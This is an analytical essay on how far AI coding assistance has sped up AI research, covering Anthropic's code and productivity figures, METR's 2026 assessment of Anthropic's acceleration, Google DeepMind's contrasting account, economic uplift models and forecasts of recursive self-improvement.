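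### The dispute over "90% of code"

Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would become less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. A commenter on the post objected that this could not be true of code that engineers commit to a shared project unless its quality had fallen badly. The commenter would have been surprised by a gain of less than fourfold.

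Both positions depend on how much a line of AI code is worth compared with a handwritten one. Suppose an engineer still writes 100 lines a day by hand and AI adds 900. Output stays below double only if an AI line is worth less than a ninth of a handwritten one, since 100 + 900/9 = 200. For output to quadruple, an AI line must be worth a third of a handwritten one.

But AI's share can reach 90% without extra code or a loss of quality. If AI writes 90 of the 100 lines an engineer produces in a day, and the engineer uses the time saved to give instructions and check the results, output stays the same. So the reader's conclusion does not follow from the share alone.

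That case doesn't describe Anthropic in 2026, because the volume of code there has grown so much since 2024. If eight times as many lines are worth four times as much in total, the average line is worth half what it was in 2024, or a quarter if the total is worth only twice as much. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa, who has modelled what the figure implies for research speed, notes that others at METR disagree with the model's assumptions.

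Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026. Even if the extra lines are well written, they could be worth less because much of the extra code does things that engineers would not have bothered to do. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Counting this as four years saved is misleading, because nobody would have assigned a person to it for that long.

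The amount of code being written has also multiplied outside the AI laboratories. GitHub received about a billion commits in 2025 and was on course for about 14 billion in 2026, so a huge rise in volume does not by itself show that research is moving faster.

### Why Claude writes 90% of the code but leads 26% of the research

A researcher who chooses an experiment, asks Claude to code it and interprets the result has led all of the work without writing any of the code. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, a Reuters story, reports that AI collaborated on more than 90% of Anthropic's research work in August and did none of it fully autonomously. If the 26% that Claude led is part of that 90%, people led roughly two-thirds of the work with AI's help.

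We would expect this pattern if the main obstacle were choosing goals and having ideas rather than writing unfamiliar code. One Anthropic employee said that people have the ideas and the models implement and test them about ten times faster than before. But people may also stay in charge because experiments are expensive, or because the company wants them to oversee its agents. The gap between 90% and 26% is therefore only weak evidence about what Claude can do.

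The rise from under 1% to 26% is also hard to interpret, because Claude may be leading extra work rather than work that people used to lead. Suppose a laboratory does 100 units of work and Claude leads one of them. Claude then becomes good enough to lead 34 extra units that nobody would otherwise have done. It now leads 35 units out of 134, or 26%, although people still lead the other 99. A comment on Redwood Research's blog similarly objects to any measure of the fraction of work that AI does, on the grounds that having AI changes what work a company takes on.

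Claude is also rating its own contribution, which could bias the ratings. A constant bias would distort the 26% figure more than the rise, but changing the model that does the rating could distort both.

### Results by type of task

None of these figures separates novel code from routine code. Anthropic's closest measure is how often Claude Code succeeds on trivial, routine, substantial and open-ended tasks. A task is open-ended if the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. Another copy of Claude judges each session and counts it as a success only if Claude Code clearly finished the task without needing correction.

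Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Vague goals therefore seem to have become a much smaller obstacle for Claude. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because engineers may have changed which open-ended tasks they gave it.

Open-ended work is often not novel. In one case, tens of thousands of training jobs began to crash after a routine upgrade, and an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the machines. Claude tried one setting after another until it found the debugging option that caused the crashes. It finished in about two hours, where a person would normally take two or three days. Although the goal was vague, the solution needed no new method and almost no new code.

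Another of Anthropic's tests comes closer to measuring research taste. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked its models what they would do next. A copy of Claude that could see how the session ended then compared each model's suggestion with what the researcher had done. Suggestions from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the time, and those from Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

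The person had done badly at these moments. At 127 other moments, where the person had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time. If researchers go wrong at one decision in ten, a model with these two scores would do better than the researcher about 24% of the time overall (0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20%), so it could be useful as a second opinion but would be a poor replacement.

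Agents have done far better on an original problem that could be scored automatically. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents tried to find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model only matched the weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as it could when trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents designed all their own experiments and reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing.

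The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to the large models Anthropic uses in its products, and people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Still, the agents had to come up with ideas and code them, and they easily beat the two researchers. That result is hard to explain if a lack of precedents is the main obstacle, but it fits Karpathy's later emphasis on verifiability.

### What Anthropic's staff report

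| When | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | Used Claude in 60% of their work and were 50% more productive |
| March 2026 | 130 people from research teams | Produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI (median) |
| October 2026 | Staff voting in informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat service | Worked about 12 times faster with the most capable internal model (average) |

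Only the 2025 survey gives much detail about the kinds of coding involved. Anthropic (2025) also interviewed 53 people and studied Claude Code records. Staff used Claude most often to fix errors and to understand existing code, which are routine jobs even in a research laboratory. They spent only slightly less time on each kind of task but produced considerably more. They would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work otherwise.

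In the March 2026 poll, people estimated their output on the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway, so the answers should not include work they took on only because AI made it easier. The answers are still impressions, and Anthropic expects the true gain to have been somewhat smaller, partly because METR has shown that developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

If the fourfold gain were accurate, it would be strong evidence against the claim that AI is of little use for novel research code. Someone who does the same mix of work four times as fast can have spent at most a quarter of their original time on tasks that AI does not speed up. If these researchers had spent half their time on novel code and AI had not helped with it, their output would have less than doubled. But if the true gain was less than twofold, they could have spent that much time on novel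 code without AI helping with it.

In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research doubts that the gain was that large. It also disputes Anthropic's estimate that the gain would need to be roughly ten times larger to double the overall pace of progress. Redwood guesses that researchers working about five times faster would be enough.

The October polls are weaker evidence than the March one. Staff voted with emoji reactions, and the figure of 12 is an average, which a few very high answers can raise a lot. If eight people answer 4 and two answer 44, the average is 12 but the median is 4. METR called these polls very loose evidence.

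Anthropic has also used small staff surveys to argue that its models could not automate research. METR reviewed the survey in the company's February 2026 risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about the risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing could have influenced people's replies. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence.

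### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR set out to measure directly whether Anthropic is producing better models faster, which staff opinions and lines of code cannot show. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, hiring and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free.

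The data included benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR did not try those models itself. Anthropic could also remove any non-public information from the published report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the details could help other developers speed up. Readers can therefore check only part of the case and have to trust METR's judgement for the rest.

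Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. In METR's main analysis, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

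That interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR's other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the scores about equally well. The result depends heavily on what one assumes about the distribution of task difficulty. Suppose models solve 40 tasks out of 100 one year, 60 the next and 80 the year after. Progress was steady if the tasks rise in difficulty by equal steps, but it sped up if the last 20 solved were much harder than the 20 before them.

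When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the change. Another possible reason it gives is that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make those models a poor comparison for Anthropic's.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a single jump with Mythos Preview, without a lasting change in pace, could explain the results for the public models alone. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times and made that explanation harder to defend. Some well-informed people had expected much less, including Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

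### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the rate of progress has risen from 1 to 2, AI supplies 0.8 of the increase and other factors supply 0.2. Without the additional help from AI, the rate would be 1.2, so that help makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 divided by 1.2). If progress has sped up only 1.4 times, the same 80% gives a factor of 1.3. These factors cover only the help AI has added since the earlier period, when staff already had weaker assistants.

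The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed on the answer. METR is confident that computing power did not grow faster than before, but it thinks other factors besides AI played a large part in the speed-up in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause.

A change of this size can happen with very little help from AI. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the industry's best scores began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. Epoch AI links that change to reasoning models and more training by trial and error. AI at the time could not have done much of that research. But METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so Anthropic's doubling came on top of whatever it had gained from the earlier change.

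METR's conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks, where the goal is clear and somebody can check the answer. METR says it is uncertain how far the gains extend to broader real-world work. AP (2026) didn't mention the limit to well-specified tasks when it reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

The assessment also measures how fast the finished models improve, not how staff write code. Anthropic's models could improve twice as fast even if AI helped only with routine code, as long as routine code had been slowing researchers down. The interviews are more relevant to novel code. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more. Some of the code for these experiments presumably implemented ideas nobody had tried before. If so, AI saved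 time on novel code once a person had supplied the idea.

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers had seen early signs that it might soon. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details about bottlenecks, among other material.

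### What Anthropic had told the public in August

Three months earlier, Anthropic had published a risk report. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) summarises the public version, in which Anthropic said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of merged code and that AI was making research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

METR also read the private version, which was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from data in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

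The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thinks they had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on its observations of current ones.

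### Google DeepMind's steadier progress

Google DeepMind gave a very different account in October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code but had not led to a significant speed-up in its AI progress. Its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to them.

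Google DeepMind's 88% is not comparable with Anthropic's figure, so it does not show that Google DeepMind relies on AI less than Anthropic does. Google DeepMind counted code changes, which can be as small as updating a library's version number, while Anthropic rated research and development work. Taken literally, the figures would suggest that AI does more independent work at Google DeepMind, since 88% of changes needed a person and so 12% did not, whereas Anthropic says that Claude did no part of its measured research work fully autonomously.

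Novelty is also unlikely to explain the difference. Both companies develop leading AI models, and there is no obvious reason why Google DeepMind's research code would be more novel than Anthropic's. If AI helped little with novel code, that should have limited both companies.

The age of the code could matter more. Google's production code has built up over many years, and AI has tended to help less in old projects, including those at the company that ordered its engineers to double their output. Google DeepMind could test this by comparing how much time AI saves in old production code and in new research projects, but it has not published such a comparison.

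The companies may also differ mainly in how fast they progressed before. If both now gain 20 points a year on the same index, but one used to gain 10 and the other 17, the first has doubled its pace while the second has sped up by only 18%, which could easily look like a steady trend. METR considers it possible that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was unusually slow. The companies also use different indexes, and METR's results for Anthropic alone ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis. At 1.1, Anthropic's progress would look much like Google DeepMind's.

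No outsider has checked Google DeepMind's figures as METR checked Anthropic's. Such checks matter because the public wording of Anthropic's August report was more reassuring than the company's private estimate. The phrase "no significant speed-up" could likewise describe a modest speed-up.

In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build its successors) a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). His remark makes the October account harder to interpret. AI may have become more useful in the intervening weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using a looser standard than the October report.

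Both statements could also be true. AI research may get harder as people use up the easier improvements. If progress would otherwise have slowed to 70% of its old pace, AI help that made research 1.43 times as fast would restore the old pace (0.7 × 1.43 ≈ 1). The company's index would then show a steady trend even though AI did a great deal of the work. At Anthropic, METR's comparison with past progress would also not detect AI help that only made up for a slowdown.

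## From faster coding to faster AI research: what the forecasts assume

Neither company's figures show how far weak help with novel code would hold research back. A simple calculation gives a rough idea. Suppose an AI researcher spends 40% of the week on routine code, 20% on novel code and 40% on other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. AI makes routine code 8 times as fast to write and novel code 1.5 times as fast, and does nothing for the rest. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes

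40/8 + 20/1.5 + 40 = 58.3 hours

which is a speed uplift of 1.71. If AI made novel code 8 times as fast too, the work would take 47.5 hours, an uplift of 2.11. If AI did nothing for novel code, it would take 65 hours, an uplift of 1.54.

So closing a more than fivefold gap between the two kinds of code makes the researcher only 23% faster overall, because the 40 hours of other work stay the same. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, the uplift would be 2.5.

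The gap matters more to someone who mostly writes new methods. With 20% routine code and 40% novel code, closing it would raise the uplift from 1.45 to 2.11. The gap also matters more as AI gets better at routine code. Once routine code takes no time, novel code makes up a quarter of the remaining work.

### When people shift their time

This calculation assumes that the researcher keeps producing the same mix of work, so other work now fills nearly 70% of the week. But when code is quick to produce, researchers can use it to replace some of that other work. A researcher who used to spend an afternoon deciding which of six designs was most promising can instead have an agent code all six and then test them.

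Economists describe how easily one kind of work replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. At σ = 0, the two kinds are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. At higher values, it pays to do more of whatever has become cheap. If the researcher divides the week in the best possible way, value uplift is

(0.4 × 8^(σ−1) + 0.2 × 1.5^(σ−1) + 0.4)^(1/(σ−1))

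The formula is undefined at σ = 1, but its result approaches 8^0.4 × 1.5^0.2 = 2.49 as σ approaches 1. In this "Cobb-Douglas" case, people divide their time as they did before AI, so they produce 8 times as much routine code.

| Speed-up on novel code | Same mix of work (σ = 0) | Some substitution (σ = 1) | Easy substitution (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.54 | 2.30 | 3.8 |
| 1.5 times | 1.71 | 2.49 | 3.9 |
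| 8 times | 2.11 | 3.48 | 5.2 |

The gap between 1.5 and 8 reduces the researcher's possible uplift by 19% to 28%, depending on σ. Changing σ from no substitution to some has a larger effect than closing that gap would, raising the uplift from 1.71 to 2.49. For forecasting how much AI coding speeds up research, how well extra code replaces thinking therefore matters at least as much as how well AI handles novel code.

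### Kwa's argument from eight times more code

Kwa estimates the value uplift from the eightfold rise in merged code per engineer at Anthropic. Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI helps with nothing else, and that a line of code is worth as much as before. In the Cobb-Douglas case, researchers still spend half their time on other work and produce the same amount of it, but they produce 8 times as much code. The value uplift is then 8^0.5, or 2.83.

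For other values of σ, let *g* be the speed-up per hour of coding and *U* the value uplift. Then

*U* = (0.5 × *g*^(σ−1) + 0.5)^(1/(σ−1))

The best share of time to spend on coding is 0.5 × *g*^(σ−1) / *U*^(σ−1). The amount of code grows by a factor of *g* times the ratio of the new share to the old one, which equals *g*^σ / *U*^(σ−1). Kwa sets this factor equal to 8 and solves for *g*.

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Value uplift |
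|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes with σ, which measures how easily code can replace other work. If code is a poor replacement, researchers spend less of their time coding, so they produce 8 times as much code only if AI makes each hour of coding enormously more productive. If code is a good replacement, they code nearly all day, and a smaller speed-up is enough. This is partly luck, because the effect of σ nearly cancels out when code output grows by about 7.4 times, which is close to the 8 times used here.

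The eightfold rise is impossible at σ = 0, because researchers who had spent half their time on other work could at most double everything they produce, including code. So either code can replace some other work at Anthropic, or many of the new lines are worth much less than the old ones.

Kwa also considers a case where AI helps less with some code, which is the closest any of these forecasts comes to including a novelty gap. This version divides code into low-stakes and high-stakes and assumes that the speed-up on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes code. If researchers used to split their coding time equally between the two, AI must now make low-stakes coding 22.6 times as fast and high-stakes coding 2.8 times as fast. Value uplift then falls from 2.83 to 2.49. Across the splits Kwa finds plausible, it lies between 2.33 and 2.66.

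The same formulas also cover the case where AI gives no help with high-stakes code. With coding time divided equally between high-stakes and low-stakes code, AI would have to make people 64 times as fast at writing low-stakes code to produce the eightfold rise, and value uplift would be 1.78. Kwa considers a case this extreme unlikely, because people now write very little code by hand. The distinction between high-stakes and low-stakes code also differs from the one between novel and routine code, since a routine change to a billing system is high-stakes and a first attempt at a new optimiser can fail harmlessly.

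### Objections to the estimate

The weakest assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. If AI code is 1.83 times as wordy, the middle of METR's very uncertain range from early 2025, then code output has grown by a factor of 4.4 after adjusting for wordiness. That adjustment lowers value uplift in the version with two kinds of code to between 1.84 and 2.08.

Nate Rush, Kwa's colleague at METR, combines several such discounts. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times. In the Cobb-Douglas case, that gives an uplift of about 1.6. Rush finds an uplift of 2 plausible but thinks Kwa puts too much weight on one measure. Rush also worries about which people the measure covers, and Kwa grants that the research speed-up would be smaller if the gains were concentrated in jobs unrelated to research.

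Kwa responds to the point about wordiness by noting that output per person was already 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI wrote most of the code. It rose to 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. Newer models don't seem much wordier, so wordiness can't explain most of that later growth. This is a good reply, but it doesn't address low-value code, which probably increases as agents get cheaper to use. Researchers may also code more than is useful because they enjoy it, whereas the formulas assume they spend their time as well as possible.

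However, AI probably helps with more than code. If it made other work just 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa's overall guess is about 2.5.

### From faster researchers to faster AI progress

If researchers work 2.5 times as fast, AI progress speeds up by less than that, because it also depends on computing power. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research set out how to convert researchers' speed into AI progress in response to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported with Mythos Preview. Greenblatt takes a fourfold gain to mean that the AI tools are worth as much to the company as having every employee work four times as fast without them. Having four times as many employees would be worth much less, because they would have to coordinate and many would be waiting for one another's results.

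In Greenblatt's model, the pace of algorithmic research is

(speed of researchers)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

Researchers who work 4 times as fast with the same computing power improve algorithms about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes roughly two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress is 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75 times as fast. The exponents used to calculate algorithmic progress from researcher speed and computing power are guesses. With an exponent of 0.3 for researcher speed, overall progress would be 1.34 times as fast, and with 0.7 it would be 2.09 times as fast.

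Greenblatt guessed that the gain was only 1.55-fold, and thought well-informed Anthropic staff would say something closer to 1.5 than to 4. But if the gain had really been fourfold, Greenblatt's median estimate of the time until AI can do all of a company's coding would have fallen from four years to 1.3. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), written just before Mythos Preview was announced, Greenblatt estimated that AI made engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic 1.6 times as fast, but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Greenblatt added that when agents fail at large tasks that are easy to check, the reason is often that the task needs new ideas or a complex method that they can't build up piece by piece.

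Applied to the researcher in the first calculation, Greenblatt's formula makes the novelty gap look smaller still:

| Speed-up on novel code | AI progress, same mix of work | AI progress, some substitution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.18 | 1.39 |
| 1.5 times | 1.23 | 1.43 |
| 8 times | 1.34 | 1.66 |

These results are hard to reconcile with METR's November estimates, which imply that AI has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. By Greenblatt's formula, researchers would have to work 3.7 times as fast to produce that speedup. If writing code of any kind took no time and the mix of work stayed the same, they would work only 2.5 times as fast. If METR's estimates and the formula are both roughly right, then AI is also helping with the 40% of the work that isn't coding, or researchers are replacing much of that work with code, which now takes less time to write. METR's result covers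 only well-specified tasks, so progress as a whole may have sped up less.

### Scarce computing power

Greenblatt's formula assumes that faster researchers can partly make up for a shortage of computing power, which may not be true. A laboratory might have enough GPUs to run 100 experiments a week but only enough researcher time to code 60. If agents let the researchers code 300, the laboratory can still run only 100, an increase of two-thirds. Any further benefit would have to come from picking the best 100 of the 300, which takes research taste.

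Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well researchers can replace computing power, using data from four leading laboratories between 2014 and 2024. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

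A shortage of computing power would make help with novel code less valuable, because a new training method usually needs larger and more frequent test runs than a repair to a data pipeline. But agents can reduce the computing power each experiment uses, and a company with plenty of AI labour could turn to research that needs fewer GPUs.

### Coding and research taste in the AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, treats coding and research taste as separate skills. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) has three stages. The first ends when an "Automated Coder" can replace a company's whole coding staff. The second ends when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" also matches the company's best researcher in taste, making all its human researchers obsolete. In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers.

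In the model, research effort equals taste multiplied by the rate at which the company can run experiments. That rate depends on both coding labour and computing power, and neither easily replaces the other. Better coding therefore helps less as computing power runs short, whereas doubling taste doubles research effort with the same number of GPUs. In the model's fastest scenarios, improvements in taste alone are enough to make each doubling of AI's abilities quicker than the last.

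A novelty gap could delay either of the first two stages, depending on its cause. If agents write novel code badly because it has few precedents, the Automated Coder arrives later, since it has to do all of the coding, not just the routine majority. If agents write novel code well once someone has supplied the idea, the gap is in research taste and delays the second stage. Most of the evidence from contests and research projects suggests that the gap is in research taste.

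The first version of the model predicted when the Automated Coder would arrive by extending METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead said they now preferred coding uplift. They estimate how long it takes for uplift minus 1 to double, and extend that trend. With each doubling, an uplift of 1.5 would become 2, then 3, then 5.

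A lasting novelty gap would break this trend. For the researcher in the first calculation, coding takes 60 hours out of 100. If AI never made novel code more than 1.5 times as fast, the coding would still take 13.3 hours even if routine code took no time, so coding uplift could never exceed 4.5. The trend might show no sign of slowing until it came close to that limit.

These forecasts have changed quickly. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Then METR published its estimates for Anthropic, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now expect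 a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They changed their forecasts because of one company's overall pace and had no new evidence about novel code.

### Kwa's simpler model

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (Kwa, 2026) describes a model with eight adjustable numbers, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model. Its central quantity is *f*, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. Kwa assumes that people work only on the remaining tasks and that no task can replace another, so AI multiplies the researchers' output by 1/(1 − *f*). Kwa also assumes that *f* was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which means AI multiplied output by between 1.33 and 2.

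Software efficiency then grows at the rate

(*L*/(1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1−β)

where *L* is the number of researchers, *C* is computing power and *S* is the efficiency already reached. The exponents α and ζ describe how much extra labour and computing power help, and β describes how quickly further improvements get harder to find. As efficiency and computing power grow, *f* rises along an S-shaped curve towards 100%, but never reaches it. The median simulation passes 99% in 2032.

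That date depends most on β and on how much better AI must become to automate the next batch of tasks. In Kwa's simulations, raising automation from 50% to 73% requires AI to improve by a factor of about 4.5 to 67.

A novelty gap would appear in this second number, because novel code would be among the last tasks that AI learned to do. The curve allows for a long delay but assumes that AI eventually learns every kind of task. If novel code made up 20% of the work and AI could never do any of it, *f* would stop at 80% and uplift at 5. We can't learn from Kwa's model whether that will happen. The model also places research taste on the same range of skills as coding, so it can't represent an agent that codes very well but has poor ideas.

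Kwa calls most of the assumptions conservative and expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people slow it down. But the numbers are educated guesses, and Kwa spent only about 15 hours on the work.

### When feedback sustains itself

Better AI speeds up AI research, which in turn produces better AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask under what conditions this feedback would be strong enough to keep accelerating progress even if researcher numbers and computing power stopped growing.

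Their estimate starts from the Epoch Capabilities Index. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. Further improvements are harder to find, and past growth rates suggest that research effort must double each time efficiency doubles to keep the same pace. To keep that pace, the extra 4.5 points therefore have to make research at least twice as productive, or about 15% more productive per point.

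They estimate that each point has recently added 9% or less to productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model available when Claude Code appeared and AI had little clear benefit. If Anthropic's staff really became 4 times as productive over those 16 points, each point added about 9%, since 1.09^16 is roughly 4. At that rate, 4.5 points make research only one and a half times as productive, and each round of feedback is weaker than the one before.

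Research would have had to become roughly ten times as productive to reach the threshold over the same 16 points. Faster coding could not have done that for the researcher in the first calculation, who would become at most 2.5 times as productive with the same mix of work, even if coding took no time. Closing the novelty gap would therefore not make progress self-sustaining unless AI also took over much of the work of choosing and interpreting experiments.

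The 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit of each extra point is rising. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call the calculation very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The doubling of pace that METR later found at Anthropic doesn't settle the question either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar model to show that progress can be fast without feeding on itself, and that feedback can pass the critical strength before anyone sees progress speed up.

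AI that helps with only some kinds of research may produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each cost $50 million, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total from $100 million to $55 million. Making it free cuts the total to $50 million, and AI can't reduce it any further. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making a finished model run faster, and least with new model designs. A novelty gap could end a spurt in the same way if the second process needed methods that AI could not invent.

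### What companies could measure

Most of the numbers in these models are guesses because AI companies publish so little. Cunningham and colleagues would like data on how fast algorithms improve inside each company, how spending divides between staff, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances came from AI. Some of these quantities may be changing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

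*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures, including trials that compare people and AI on research tasks, staff surveys, the number of researchers, and how they spend their time. Time records could reveal a novelty gap if companies separated novel from routine code. In the first calculation, novel code takes up 20% of the week before AI, and its share rises to 23% if AI makes it only 1.5 times as fast but falls to 5% if AI makes it 8 times as fast. Time shares can reveal a gap only if the mix of work stays much the same. In the Cobb-Douglas case, novel code's share would stay at 20% with or without a gap.

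### New results outside the laboratories

If AI were already speeding up research everywhere, public records of discoveries should show it. In August, METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes in the pace of discovery in three fields.

| Field | Examples | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Software vulnerabilities | OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had 6 in 2025 and 39 by early August 2026 | Sharp acceleration |
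| Mathematics | AI helped solve three problems from well-known lists in 2026, and monthly papers in combinatorics doubled between January and July | Some acceleration, hard to measure |
| Optimisation | The chess program Stockfish kept improving at about its usual rate, and so did most of the other six series | No clear acceleration |

Programs can quickly check optimisation results, so quick checking can't fully explain where AI helps most. METR suggests that people may have spent far more on AI searches for vulnerabilities than on optimisation, that AI may be better suited to some fields, or that companies may keep their best algorithms secret. The long-running optimisation contests may also have few easy improvements left, whereas ordinary software still contains many undiscovered flaws. The study came out before the NanoGPT record's big drop in October.

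METR's conclusion about mathematics was soon out of date. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson (2026) describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem, open since the late 1970s, concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. Their formulas differ only in some plus and minus signs, but the proofs show that the permanent, unlike the determinant, cannot be calculated efficiently using only addition and multiplication. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every logical step.

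A day later, OpenAI released AI solutions to two problems in optimisation. Sophie Huiberts (2026) calls them the field's two big open problems in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. One solution is a new algorithm for linear programming, the problem of finding the best plan under fixed limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule for a given number of lorries. The number of arithmetic steps the algorithm needs doesn't depend on how many digits the input numbers have. Researchers had looked for such an algorithm for decades.

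AI produced these results despite a lack of precedents, and an original algorithm is much closer to a new research method than a bug fix is. How much of the originality came from people is less clear. METR quotes Anthropic's account of an employee with no mathematical career who asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. But METR warns that human expertise can also go into choosing the problem, training the model and checking the answer.

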